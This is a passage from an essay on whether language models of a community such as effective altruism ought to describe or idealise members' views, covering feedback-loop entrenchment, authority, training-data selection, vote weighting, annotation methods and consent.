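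The best reply is to allow only corrections that don't depend on the builder's judgement. Suppose GiveWell, which evaluates charities for the movement, lowers its estimate of how much good a charity does, but members go on quoting the old figure because they haven't heard. A model that gives the new figure corrects them using a source they already trust, and the builder can publish a list of such corrections for anyone to check. This reply works for out-of-date facts and errors of arithmetic, but not for the disputes members care about most, such as how much the far future matters, because the two sides wouldn't agree on what counts as a correction.

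### Entrenchment

A second argument for idealising is about what a descriptive model might do to the community it describes:

1. Members will consult a model of their community, and its answers will influence what they think and write.
2. A builder who keeps the model up to date will train it on what they write.
3. A descriptive model will therefore give present opinions extra support on each round, whether or not they are right.
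4. This will make mistaken opinions harder to correct.
5. So a builder who wants the community to correct its mistakes has a reason not to build a purely descriptive model.

Something similar can happen without a model. *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* complains that talks at EA Global, the movement's main conference, concentrated on risks to humanity's survival. The writer counted 11.5 hours of talks on these risks in 2018, against 7.5 on poverty and animals together. The writer attended only every second conference, and many leading people in poverty work didn't go at all. Each absence made the next conference less attractive to others who shared their interests. The writer predicted that after a couple of years a survey of attendees would show that most favoured the dominant cause, but only because everyone else had stopped coming. CEA's curator for the conference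 disputed the figures, classifying only 25% of talks as being about AI and other catastrophic risks, but the curator included talks on general topics, which the writer had left out. It is plausible that people would drift away like this whichever count is used, though more slowly if the curator's is right.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct evidence for language models. It begins with a mathematical model in which a group of users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user gathers evidence privately and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and announces the result to everyone. Users treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

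Whether this does lasting damage depends on three numbers: how many users there are (n), how much weight the AI gives to each user's belief (λ₁), and how much weight each user gives to the AI's (λ₂). A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally trustworthy as one's own. The group is certain to miss the truth if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 50 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is 0.5, so the recycled confidence fades and new evidence outweighs it. With 200 users and the same weights, the product is 2, so the recycled confidence grows faster than the evidence can correct it, and everyone becomes sure of a false answer.

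A larger community does not necessarily face a greater risk of lock-in, because the weights can shrink as the group grows. A descriptive model could average its users' beliefs, giving each of 200 users a weight of 1/200, and express no more confidence than one typical member. The product is then 200 × 1/200 × λ₂ = λ₂, so lock-in would require members to trust the model more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues mention that people tend to reduce their trust as groups get bigger.

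They also ran a simulation with 100 agents, each played by a small language model. The agents held opinions on a topic taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They consulted an authority that supposedly had expertise but only summarised the agents' own opinions, so it was a descriptive model that its users mistook for an expert. On all four topics the agents converged on one end of the range of opinion. In one run they began in two opposed camps, with an average near the middle, and 200 rounds later nearly all of them were close to one extreme. The loop produced a new consensus instead of preserving the original opinions, which isn't quite what the entrenchment argument predicts. Since the agents were language models, the result may also reflect how such models respond to an authority more than how people do. In the Korean reactor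 study, simulated citizens changed their minds quite differently from real ones.

Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year, and measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were. For concepts about morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the study's main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed individual heavy users and controlled for other influences, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call their evidence preliminary. Variety in what people ask a chatbot about is also a fairly indirect measure of variety in what they believe.

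Removing machine-written posts from the training data is not enough to solve the problem. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that this keeps the data clean, but the people who write it are still influenced by earlier models. However, *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), which is about the Hakka language community, cautions that a community's language may not narrow the way it does in models trained on their own output. AI assistance might even lead to more writing in a minority language without making it much less varied.

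The main weakness of the argument is that an idealised model creates the same loop. Members would consult it, repeat its answers and supply the text for its next version, so it would entrench the builder's ideal instead of the members' opinions. A descriptive model that reports the full spread of views might also make opinion less entrenched, because the 70 quiet doubters in the earlier example would learn from it that they were the majority.

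Supporters of idealising can answer that their model brings in something from outside the feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking, and abilities that an AI didn't learn from people, among the forces that might prevent lock-in. A model idealised by adding information has a source of correction that a purely descriptive model lacks. But this argument only supports idealising by adding facts. A model of the movement's declared principles would repeat the same texts on every round, and could be harder to correct than the members are.

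There are also ways to weaken the loop without idealising. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed body of training data among several models and retrained them on their own output ten times. Quality and variety declined less with several different models than with a single one. In a simulation of writers who use AI assistance, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) found that fully personalised models barely changed the variety of language (0.171 on its scale, compared with about 0.175 at the start). Qiu and colleagues, however, think personalisation would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both can be true, since personalised models could preserve the differences between members while making each member surer of what they already thought. For a community, several models by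 different builders seem better, because members could then compare the answers.

### Authority

The handbook dispute was partly about accuracy, but its critics were also unhappy that one organisation had so much influence over what effective altruism meant. The critic who counted the pages felt that CEA was using its strong position to "dominate the conversation" and then calling the result a consensus. The corresponding argument about models is:

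1. Newcomers, journalists and members themselves will treat an official-looking account of what a community ought to think as a guide to what it stands for.
2. Whoever writes that account therefore gains power to speak for the members.
3. Nobody should exercise that power without the members' consent or some office that the members recognise.
4. A model-builder usually has neither.
5. So a builder usually shouldn't publish an idealised model in the community's name.

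Unlike the misrepresentation argument, this one applies even when the label is accurate. Suppose a company publishes "The Effective Altruism Ideal: what members would think after careful reflection", with a clear explanation of its method. Readers would not mistake it for a survey, but employers in the movement might still use it to test applicants' understanding, and members who disagreed with it would have to explain why. It would become an unofficial statement of what members should believe, written by people they did not choose.

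A critic could object that describing also gives the builder power, because the builder has to decide who counts as a member, how to word the questions and how to weight the answers. In the handbook dispute, the share of effective altruists who put AI or the far future first could be anywhere from about a tenth to two-thirds, depending on who was counted. Dalton made a similar point about letting members decide, arguing that the movement's "electorate" is ill-defined and that democracy is a poor way to make editorial decisions.

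However, outsiders can check a description against evidence, which they can't do with most ideals. The critic of the handbook had no special standing, but could cite survey results that CEA had to answer. The defender's count also drew an objection about the people it left out. If CEA had claimed that the handbook gave the views members would hold after ten years of reflection, neither figure would have refuted it. So describers do have power, but members can resist it more easily than they can resist an idealiser's.

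The argument is weakest where the community has already authorised someone to state its ideals. A Catholic developer who trains a model on encyclicals is reporting an ideal that Church officials wrote, and needs authority only to interpret it. Effective altruists have no equivalent officials, and consulting "leaders" doesn't solve this problem. *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* notes that a single organisation chose whom to invite to the movement's leaders' events, and that the invitees tended to share its priorities.

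The same post considers letting anyone publish a rival handbook. This would reduce the power of any one author, but the writer worried that people with a different agenda could then take over the movement, for example by publishing a handbook claiming that effective altruism is all about Fair Trade. The post also considers requiring anything that claims to represent the movement to give at least 20% of its space to each main cause. That is easy to check, but it would make a cause with 5% support look as popular as one with 20%. For models, allowing rivals seems less risky than setting a quota, as long as each builder has to name the standard used, because a model labelled a "Fair Trade reading of effective altruism" would mislead few people.

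### Three uses

Which of these arguments matters most depends on what someone wants from the model.

In the first case, a researcher studying a harmful community, such as an online forum where people encourage one another's eating disorders, may want to know how regular members persuade a newcomer to fast, so that moderators can recognise it earlier. An idealised model would leave this out. The self-correction argument doesn't apply, because the forum isn't committed to finding the truth. The entrenchment argument is a reason to keep the model away from the forum's members, not to improve the model's opinions. The misrepresentation argument applies fully. It is also a reason to avoid exaggeration, because a researcher who selects only the most shocking posts will miss members who offer sympathy or try to talk others out of fasting. An accurate model could still generate dangerous advice,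 but the researcher can restrict access to it.

A newcomer who asks what effective altruists think also needs a description. The answer is an assertion about members, so only facts about them can make it true. *EA is more than longtermism* gives a practical reason for accuracy, because people who care about farmed animals but reject longtermism might leave if they think the movement is only about longtermism. If enough of them left, the false description would become more accurate. The newcomer also needs to know why members hold unfamiliar views, and on this point Dalton's defence of the long section on AI was reasonable. A model can take three paragraphs to explain why a minority of members put AI first, provided that it states the percentage beforehand.

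The third person is a member who asks what to do, such as the donor with $1,000 whose father died in a hospice. Telling the donor that 40 in 100 members would approve of the gift gives them some information but doesn't advise them. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, good advice depends on an accurate understanding of which means serve which ends, and on whether the listener has reason to pursue the end. A count of opinions doesn't provide either of these. Idealising is most useful here, because the donor would want the latest evidence about charities even if few members had read it.

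But the donor's reasons aren't necessarily the community's. Declared principles might settle what the donor should do as an effective altruist, but what the donor should do overall also depends on gratitude, promises and the family's wishes, about which a model of effective altruism has no special competence. A builder who treats the broader question as the narrower one will give confident advice to someone who never agreed to the standard behind it. The authority argument therefore has some force here too, although the donor can at least reject the advice if told which standard it rests on.

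### Reporting views and giving advice separately

The same person may want to know both what members think and what to do, so a builder could combine the two aims. The model would first report the spread of members' views, with the date and the population. It would then give advice under a separate heading, naming the standard it had used. For the donor, the first part might be (with invented percentages), "Of the members surveyed in 2024, 40% would approve of the gift and 45% would not; the rest were unsure." The second might be, "By the principle of impartiality, as worded on the movement's official site, the money would do more good elsewhere." Either part could be wrong and be corrected without affecting the other, the first by a new survey and the second by better evidence about charities or a closer reading of the principle.

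This addresses many of the points in the four arguments. The builder makes no false claims about members and can still correct their mistakes. Minority views remain visible, which should weaken the feedback loop, and anyone who dislikes the standard can see what it is. The builder could also offer advice under two or three standards, so that no single ideal appears official.

Some evidence suggests that the reporting part is feasible. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions tend to repeat the same answer when they should vary it in proportion to a population's views. When asked to state the proportions instead, the same models had less than half the error, measured against human surveys. So a builder should have the model report percentages and not expect it to act as a different member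 each time. A model may have much less information about a small movement than about the populations in large surveys, though, and a builder who has survey results could supply them.

The design doesn't settle whom to count, so the first part could be a precise report about the wrong people. Percentages for separate questions also don't show which opinions the same people tend to hold. In the second part, naming a standard lets users see the builder's choice but doesn't justify it, and most users will probably read whichever standard appears first.

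Keeping the parts separate may be difficult too. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) compared the examples that models generate with what the same models gave as the average and the ideal, and found that the examples often drift from the average towards the ideal. A user who ignores the headings and asks for "a typical member's reply" may therefore get one that is partly idealised but not labelled as such. Some tasks, such as drafting a forum post or playing an opponent in a debate, don't allow headings, so the model's builder has to choose between describing the movement and idealising it.

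Even when the labels work, each part can change how people read the other. A Catholic who learns that 84% of US Catholics would allow birth control and then reads that Church teaching forbids it might conclude that the teaching is out of date, or that most Catholics are in error. The builder has endorsed neither conclusion but could make one more likely by changing the order.

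## Building the training data for each aim

JoyOptimizer planned to take 60% of the training text from EA Forum posts above a certain level of karma, the forum's vote score. The rest would come from five books, from articles and blog posts, and from the websites of organisations such as Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. It would also include "rationalism", the writings of a neighbouring online community interested in how to reason well, including the blogs Overcoming Bias and Slate Star Codex and a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction. JoyOptimizer put question marks in place of the percentages for these other sources and asked how much "mindshare" each source had in a typical effective altruist.

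The plan mixes texts that members wrote with texts that they read or admire, and it selects posts by popularity. Some of these choices suit a descriptive model and others suit a normative one. The aim usually affects which texts a builder should include, how much weight to give each, what dates to cover, how to label examples and whose consent to ask for.

### Sources

A descriptive model needs text in which members from every part of the movement express their own views. Text for a normative model can come from anyone, as long as it states the model's standard or applies it correctly. For example, a philosopher who has never heard of effective altruism could contribute to a model of what is right, but not to one of what members think.

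People can exclude the same text for descriptive or normative reasons. One respondent gave a descriptive reason for excluding the Harry Potter story, worrying that a model trained on it might recommend Transfiguration, a branch of magic, as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, when effective altruists don't believe in magic. The respondent also doubted that characters who are malevolent or very cynical about humanity would push the model in a good direction. This objection is normative because it would still apply if half the movement were cynical about humanity.

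JoyOptimizer estimated that the five books came to 3.3 megabytes. *The Alignment Problem*, about AI, and *The Precipice*, about risks to humanity's survival, made up 1.9 megabytes of this, or 58%. A builder who adds all five books whole gives most of the book text to AI and catastrophic risk only because those two books are long. The organisations' websites pose a different problem because they express corporate beliefs. One respondent warned that Open Philanthropy works closely with Good Ventures, a foundation, so its grants might reflect the foundation's interests as well as the research.

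In Grieve and colleagues' terms, the variety of language that JoyOptimizer's mix represents might be "things effective altruists read". They recommend identifying the target variety's main subdivisions beforehand and sampling from each, because collecting whatever is convenient usually produces a less representative sample. For effective altruism, the subdivisions could include animal advocates, AI researchers, people in global health, and donors who have ordinary jobs and rarely post. The subdivisions should also cover ways of communicating, such as posts, comments and speech.

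Two respondents did suggest using speech as training data. One proposed transcripts of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The other thought the best way to find out what the community thinks was to attend or record its discussion courses and events until no new perspectives came up. This second suggestion is probably the best in the thread for a descriptive model, because many people who would never write a forum post will talk in a discussion group. The same respondent wanted the model to develop ideas from fundamental principles instead of reflecting specific ones.

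After choosing the sources, the builder has to sort the writers into communities. Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, collected 16 million comments from 112 Reddit forums and grouped the same users in five ways, including by the forums they used, by how similar their writing was, and by who replied to whom. They then fine-tuned a model on each grouping. A classifier was best at identifying which of ten communities the generated text was imitating when users were grouped by forum (a score of 0.26, where chance is about 0.1) and worst when they were grouped by similarity of writing (0.13). But the forum-based model produced the text least like real comments, and the similarity-based model produced the text most like them.

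This trade-off matters to anyone who wants a model to sound distinctively like an effective altruist. Exaggerating whatever sets the group apart can make a model easier to recognise, but real members often write like everyone else. Ghaffari and colleagues also kept only users with at least ten comments across at least two forums. This is a sensible way to get enough text per person, but it drops occasional participants and people who post in only one forum, who might be the members a builder wants.

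A builder who wants to model reflective views also needs evidence of members changing their minds, such as posts in which people explain why they abandoned a cause, or transcripts of a deliberative poll with each participant's answers before and after. This kind of text is much scarcer than ordinary argument.

### Weighting by members or by text

Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, of whom 700 favour cause X and 300 favour cause Y. Each supporter of X writes one post a year, and each supporter of Y writes four.

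| | Members | Posts | Share of members | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause X | 700 | 700 | 70% | 37% |
| Cause Y | 300 | 1,200 | 30% | 63% |

A model trained on all the posts would learn from text in which Y has a 63% majority. That share is right if the builder wants to predict what the forum will publish next year, but badly wrong if the aim is to represent members.

To correct it, the builder divides each group's share of members by its share of the text and uses the result as a weight:

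weight for X = 0.70 / 0.368 = 1.9

weight for Y = 0.30 / 0.632 = 0.475

The training program would sample each post about X four times as often as each post about Y. The weighted total for X is 700 × 1.9 = 1,330 and for Y is 1,200 × 0.475 = 570, so Y now makes up 30% of the combined 1,900. The builder can get the same result without knowing anyone's favourite cause by giving each author the same total weight, so that each post by someone who wrote four gets a quarter of that weight.

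Weighting authors equally stops working when some members never write. If 200 of X's supporters are silent, the authors are 500 supporters of X and 300 of Y, and Y's share rises to 37.5%. The builder could correct the share by surveying all the members and weighting the authors to match the 70:30 split. But this assumes that the silent supporters of X think like the ones who post. They may favour X for more mundane reasons, or with less confidence, and weighting can't recover opinions that nobody wrote down.

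Karma may not reflect how many members support each cause. Suppose one in ten members votes, and voters approve every post supporting their own cause and ignore the rest. A post about X then gets 70 points and a post about Y gets 30. But if Y's supporters vote four times as often, just as they write four times as often, the post about Y gets 120.

| How the builder selects posts | Y's share if all members vote equally often | Y's share if Y's supporters vote four times as often |
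|---|---|---|
| Every post counts equally | 63% | 63% |
| Each post counts in proportion to its karma | 42% | 75% |
| Only posts with at least 50 karma | 0% | 63% |
| Each author counts equally | 30% | 30% |

So karma can partly correct for prolific writers, or it can count their enthusiasm twice. A threshold is the most worrying option because it can remove an opinion held by three in ten members. JoyOptimizer wanted both a threshold and extra weight for higher karma, and also asked how karma related to page views. They were inclined to weight the GiveWell and 80,000 Hours blogs by readership, but neither blog published view counts. A respondent thought page views might better represent the wider community, while technical posts might represent its professionals. Even good view counts, though, would not have shown how many readers agreed with a post.

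For a normative model, the builder weights the training data according to the standard. If the standard favours Y, the builder might still include many posts about X, but as arguments for the model to answer.

### What votes select

High karma might at least pick out good posts. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various methods could predict which comments a community would approve of. Using 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, it compared those in the top 5% by score with those below the 70th percentile. Each method's score was how often it ranked an approved comment above a less approved one, so guessing scores 0.5.

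Ranking comments by how inoffensive they were scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The best method, a small model trained separately on each community's votes, scored 0.74. Prompted chat models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, scored at most 0.62, and with simple prompts they rejected over 80% of the comments that communities had valued. They tended to miss inside references, casual humour and personal experience. Newer models may do better, but a chat model asked to filter a forum for "high-quality" posts will probably apply a general idea of quality and discard some of what makes the community distinctive.

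The votes that Goyal and colleagues used are therefore evidence of local taste, which a descriptive model needs to learn. A model trained only on the top posts will learn that taste but miss the members who don't share it. It seems better to keep the unpopular posts and label every post with its score in training, for instance in a line before the text. The model can then learn both that some members hold a view and that others dislike it.

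One respondent thought that raw votes were a poor guide, because people upvote posts that frighten them and downvote posts that challenge their biases. The proposed correction, with the symbols simplified, was:

score = [(U/V − ∛a) − (D/V − ∛b)²] × V/Q + f

U, D and V are a post's upvotes, downvotes and views, and Q is the average number of views in that quarter. The bias terms are a, the fraction of upvotes that came from fear, other negative emotions or uncritical reading, and b, the fraction of downvotes that came from the voters' biases. The last term, f, rewards posts that other posts mention.

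The respondent offered this formula "for inspiration", and it doesn't do what they intended. A post with an average 1,000 views, 50 upvotes, 10 downvotes and no mentions scores about 0.05 with no bias. If someone decides that 1% of the upvotes, or half a vote, came from fear, the score falls to −0.17, because the cube root of 0.01 is 0.22. If they instead decide that half the downvotes were unfair, the score should rise, but it falls to −0.56, because squaring turns the correction into a penalty. A simpler formula, [U × (1 − a) − D × (1 − b)] / V, would remove the biased votes without these effects.

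The repaired formula would still be normative. Suppose 100 members upvote an alarming post about AI, and an editor concludes that 60 of them did so out of fear. Those 60 members still approve of the post, so a descriptive model should reflect their approval and, ideally, the fear behind it. Removing their votes idealises the community by representing how it would vote if it were calmer, and requires somebody to decide which reasons for voting are good. Just after stating that the model should be descriptive, JoyOptimizer asked how to calculate the bias in upvotes. The respondent suggested averaging estimates from the forum's editors and from users familiar with emotional reasoning and marketing tricks, or asking a focus group.

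Other corrections to votes are descriptive. A builder can remove votes from bots and duplicate accounts because they don't come from members. If some people upvote long posts to thank the author, the builder could survey voters and discount the votes of those who didn't agree with the post. Members' answers could show that these corrections are mistaken, but no answer from a frightened voter would show that fear is an acceptable reason to vote.

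### Dates

JoyOptimizer also planned to favour newer posts "according to a ?? curve". One common curve halves a post's weight at fixed intervals. With a two-year half-life, a post from four years ago counts a quarter as much as one from today.

A descriptive model needs something like this, since opinion in the movement changed a great deal between 2015 and 2024. But the curve only reduces the influence of old opinions, so a model trained on several years of text will still blend them with newer ones. Ghaffari and colleagues used Reddit content from January 2022 to April 2026, and opinions about AI, for example, probably changed during that time. The builder can limit the data to a short window, or include the date with each text and ask the model for the views of a particular year. A short window gives a cleaner description but less text, which may not be enough for a small movement.

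A respondent pointed out that favouring new posts leaves the fundamentals underrepresented, because nobody reposts them. This matters for a descriptive model if members still believe the old texts without restating them, which a survey or a count of recent citations could help to establish. In a model of declared principles, a text's weight should depend on its legal status, not its age. *Humanae Vitae* should still have full weight in a model of Catholic teaching nearly 60 years after its publication, while a document that the Church has since replaced should have none. A model that corrects members' factual mistakes needs to be trained on the newest evidence.

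### Labels

Builders often need people to label examples, for instance by judging which of two replies to the donor is better or whether a reply is acceptable. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of asking. Descriptive labelling asks annotators for their own judgement, so the labels work like a detailed survey. Prescriptive labelling asks them to apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines.

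In an experiment to illustrate the difference, 60 annotators were randomly assigned to three groups of 20, and all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, made the same judgement with only a short definition.

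| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here, agreement of 73.9% is only a little better than chance. The kappa of 0.20 implies that annotators assigning labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed about 67% of the time.

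The control group is the most useful part of the experiment for a model-builder. Its members were supposed to apply a standard, but they agreed no better than people giving their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts. So a builder who tells annotators to prefer "impartial" answers, with a one-sentence definition, will probably collect the annotators' own views of the hospice gift and mistake them for the standard. To get prescriptive labels, the builder has to work through cases in the guidelines, such as whether a gift from money set aside for personal spending counts, and whether a promise the donor made to the father changes the answer.

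High agreement shows only that annotators applied the guidelines in the same way. Guidelines that told people to reject every gift outside global health would also produce high agreement. The advantage of guidelines, as Röttger and colleagues point out, is that they make the encoded belief visible, so others can challenge it.

Descriptive and prescriptive labelling also need different annotators. Descriptive labels have to come from members, and capturing the spread of opinion on each item faithfully takes dozens or even hundreds of them. Reducing their answers to a majority label would discard the minority views that the builder was trying to record. For prescriptive labels, a few well-trained outsiders may do better than members, who might follow their own convictions instead of the guidelines. Disagreement between prescriptive annotators means that someone made a mistake or that the guidelines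 have a gap, whereas disagreement between descriptive annotators may reflect a real difference of opinion, though carelessness is hard to rule out.

Annotators with good guidelines might still not use them. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had one pair of annotators label sentences as subjective or objective in the usual way, with 12 guidelines to consult. Another pair recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers derived the label from those records. The first pair reported relying increasingly on their own criteria and checking the guidelines mainly for hard cases. The second pair couldn't do that, but they took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences instead of 60, and they agreed much less about which guidelines applied than about the resulting label. The study had only four annotators, but its method would suit a normative model,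 since a builder could see whether an answer got its label because of impartiality or for some other reason.

### Labels of fact and labels of violation

The builder could ask annotators only factual questions, which might seem safer than asking them for moral judgements. One such question is "Does this answer favour someone because they are close to the donor?" If the annotator says yes, the builder can automatically label the answer a violation of impartiality.

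*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this shortcut with four invented codes, covering office clothes, school meals, dogs in flats and comments on a forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. Some participants only said whether an item had each feature, and the researchers counted any prohibited feature as a violation. Others saw the code and said whether the item violated it. The study used 2,000 items for each code, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition.

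Logically the two methods should give the same results, but people were less likely to find a violation when they judged it directly. The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the fact-finders what the judgement was for didn't remove the difference. Participants who judged violations seemed to give close cases the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because they thought wrongly condemning someone was worse than misdescribing a photograph.

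Models trained on the factual labels were also harsher than people who judged violations directly. These models lost about as much accuracy as models did when the researchers corrupted 20–40% of the labels or discarded 50–95% of the data.

The right labelling method for a model of a community depends on the aim. Balagopalan and colleagues treat people's direct judgements as the right answer because they want automated systems to reproduce human judgement. A builder describing how effective altruists apply impartiality should do the same, and ask members directly whether a gift to the hospice violates it. Someone modelling the literal wording of a declared principle might prefer the labels of fact, and accept that the model will be stricter than any member. Balagopalan and colleagues call their direct judgements "normative labels", but the labels record how people do judge, so a model trained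 on them could be descriptive in the sense used here. They also note that both of Röttger and colleagues' kinds of labelling count as "descriptive" in their own terms. They advise publishing the exact prompts that annotators saw, which would let readers work out what the labels mean, whatever they are called.

### Training examples from members' words

Most models now answer questions, so the builder has to turn a community's text into pairs of questions and answers. The simplest way is to use the members' exact words as the answers. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, collected 2.6 million tweets about eating disorders, dieting and body image, and identified communities by finding clusters of users who retweeted one another. The six communities included one that promoted eating disorders and one that criticised diet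 culture. The researchers paired each selected tweet with an instruction such as "What would you tweet?" and used the unedited tweet as the answer.

No editor tidied up the opinions, which is a strength in a descriptive model of a harmful community. But where a community had more than 10,000 tweets, the researchers kept only the 10,000 that were most predictable to another model trained on Twitter in general. They describe these tweets as the highest quality. This filter removes gibberish, but it may also remove a community's slang and its oddest opinions. The researchers also removed hashtags, which often indicate the topic in these communities.

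Then they added 52,000 general examples so that the model could still follow instructions. Members' tweets made up about 16% of the training examples for the largest communities and about 5% for the community critical of diet culture, which had 2,900 tweets. A builder can justify adding the general examples, but they also reflect their authors' attitudes, and the model may reproduce those attitudes when someone asks about a subject the members never tweeted about.

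He, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, had GPT-4o write the examples instead. For each topic, they gave it batches of 50 comments from several Reddit communities and told it to rely on those comments, not its prior knowledge. It wrote open-ended questions with an answer for each community. One question was how the government should tax legal marijuana. The answer for a liberal forum was that taxes should fund public services and health initiatives, while the answer for an anarcho-capitalist forum was "Minimal or no taxes to prevent black markets." They then fine-tuned smaller models on these answers. The method costs about $2 for five political communities and produces models that can answer a questionnaire, which raw comments don't train them to do.

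It has weaknesses as description, though. Each community gets one answer per question, so if 55% of a forum wants low taxes and 45% wants high ones, the model learns only one side or a compromise. The instructions were also to produce questions that different communities would answer differently. This makes the contrast clear but leaves out what the communities agree on, so a liberal model and a conservative model may differ more than liberals and conservatives do.

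GPT-4o also wrote the multiple-choice survey used to test the models. He and colleagues call the survey's answers "semi-ground truths" and had people check them. The check helps, but if GPT-4o misreads a community in the same way in both sets of questions, a model can score well by learning the misreading.

Later work has improved on parts of this. *CommunityBench* (2026) draws 12,149 test items from 6,919 communities and records how much each community disagrees internally, so a builder can at least see when a single answer would mislead. But matching a community's overall profile may not be enough, since *Handle with CARE* (2026) found that models' gains on such profiles mostly disappeared on individual posts.

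Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, try to learn what a community accepts without asking anyone. A program represents accepted replies as points in a mathematical space, with similar meanings close together. For a new conversation, it finds similar past conversations and checks how crowded the space is around each candidate reply. It labels replies in crowded regions as preferred and those in empty regions as dispreferred, then uses these pairs to train the model. The results mostly beat those of simpler methods when judged by human annotators, experts and other models.

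The paper describes acceptance as a descriptive signal that shouldn't be taken for endorsement or consent, and says it reflects the people "most able or willing to participate". The training method also makes it harder to capture the full spread of views. A respectable minority opinion will often sit in a thinly populated region, and a method that prefers crowded regions will push the model away from it and towards more typical views.

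### Training examples from a standard

Someone building a normative model of effective altruism usually starts with too little text. The official lists of principles run to a few pages, and a model fine-tuned on those alone can't be expected to give good advice about specific subjects such as hospices.

One solution is to have a model expand the principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle and revises it. The revised answers become training examples. If the draft tells the donor that any gift to charity is equally good, a critique based on scope sensitivity would lead the model to compare how many people each gift would help. Gerard and Volkova object that such methods assume a community can state its norms in advance, which many informal or marginalised communities can't easily do. Effective altruists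 publish lists of their values, so they can do this more easily than most communities.

A model given a brief principle is probably in the same position as the control group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. It has to fill the gaps from its earlier general training. The builder can reduce this gap-filling by writing out hard cases, as for human annotators, and by having members check a sample of the revisions.

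Another solution is to select exemplars, meaning existing texts that meet the standard. The respondent who distrusted votes would have used only the appendix of *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to effective altruism, with its "five key questions", in case the model mistook examples in the chapters, such as medical triage in Rwanda, for fundamental parts of the movement. This is a shrewd choice for a model of the principles but would be a mistake for a descriptive model, because members do think with such examples. The respondent would also have left out *The Precipice* because they thought people could read it as appealing to emotion over reason, although it is hard to describe the movement's thinking about the far future without it.

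The builder could also let the community write the principles. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on principles drawn from the results. A similar exercise among effective altruists would partly answer the objection about authority, because members would have chosen the standard themselves.

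It would also combine the two aims, because the vote describes which principles members endorse and the model then applies those principles even where members don't. Its builder would still need to decide who can vote. Voting on principles one at a time can also produce a contradictory set, as it did for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a model trained on that set has to resolve the conflict in a way nobody voted for.

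An older approach took its standard of behaviour from a children's comic. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) started with a classifier that Spencer Frazier, one of the paper's co-authors, and other colleagues had trained in 2019 on *Goofus & Gallant*, in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The researchers adapted the classifier to plot summaries and used it to penalise GPT-2, an early language model, for sentences describing bad behaviour. According to human annotators, such sentences became 27% rarer in one set of stories and 31% rarer in another. The largest reduction, 61%, was for everyday stories, where the comic-based classifier had worked poorly and the researchers had collected new labels.

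Peng and colleagues define normative behaviour as behaviour that conforms to a society's expectations, and say that the comic reflects Western society at the time of its creation. So their standard partly described one society's injunctive norms at one time, which is acceptable as long as the builder says so.

### Consent

When someone suggested using Facebook, Slack and Discord groups, JoyOptimizer asked whether the movement regarded those conversations as public, and wanted to be sure the participants consented. The person who suggested them replied that regarding them as public was definitely not the norm, and admitted they hadn't considered that a model might leak text from its training data. JoyOptimizer asked about consent only for the chat groups, not for the forum, which another participant had already scraped and offered for download with authors' names, votes and comments.

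Forum authors know that strangers can read their posts, but they haven't necessarily agreed to have a program imitate them. This matters most for people in trouble, who have the most to lose. Chu and colleagues considered it impractical and potentially unethical to give members of eating-disorder communities a screening questionnaire, so they gave it to language models instead. This spared members some intrusive questions, but it meant using their tweets to build models that answered on their behalf. The same dilemma arises in Gerard and Volkova's work, which covers eating-disorder support groups. Methods that learn from existing posts are most attractive for such communities because questioning their members directly could cause harm.

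Anonymising the data helps to some extent. Ghaffari and colleagues provide a step that replaces usernames with codes and removes links and personal names. In a small movement, though, readers may still recognise an author from an unusual argument or a story about a job, and the training data for a descriptive model has to include the unusual arguments.

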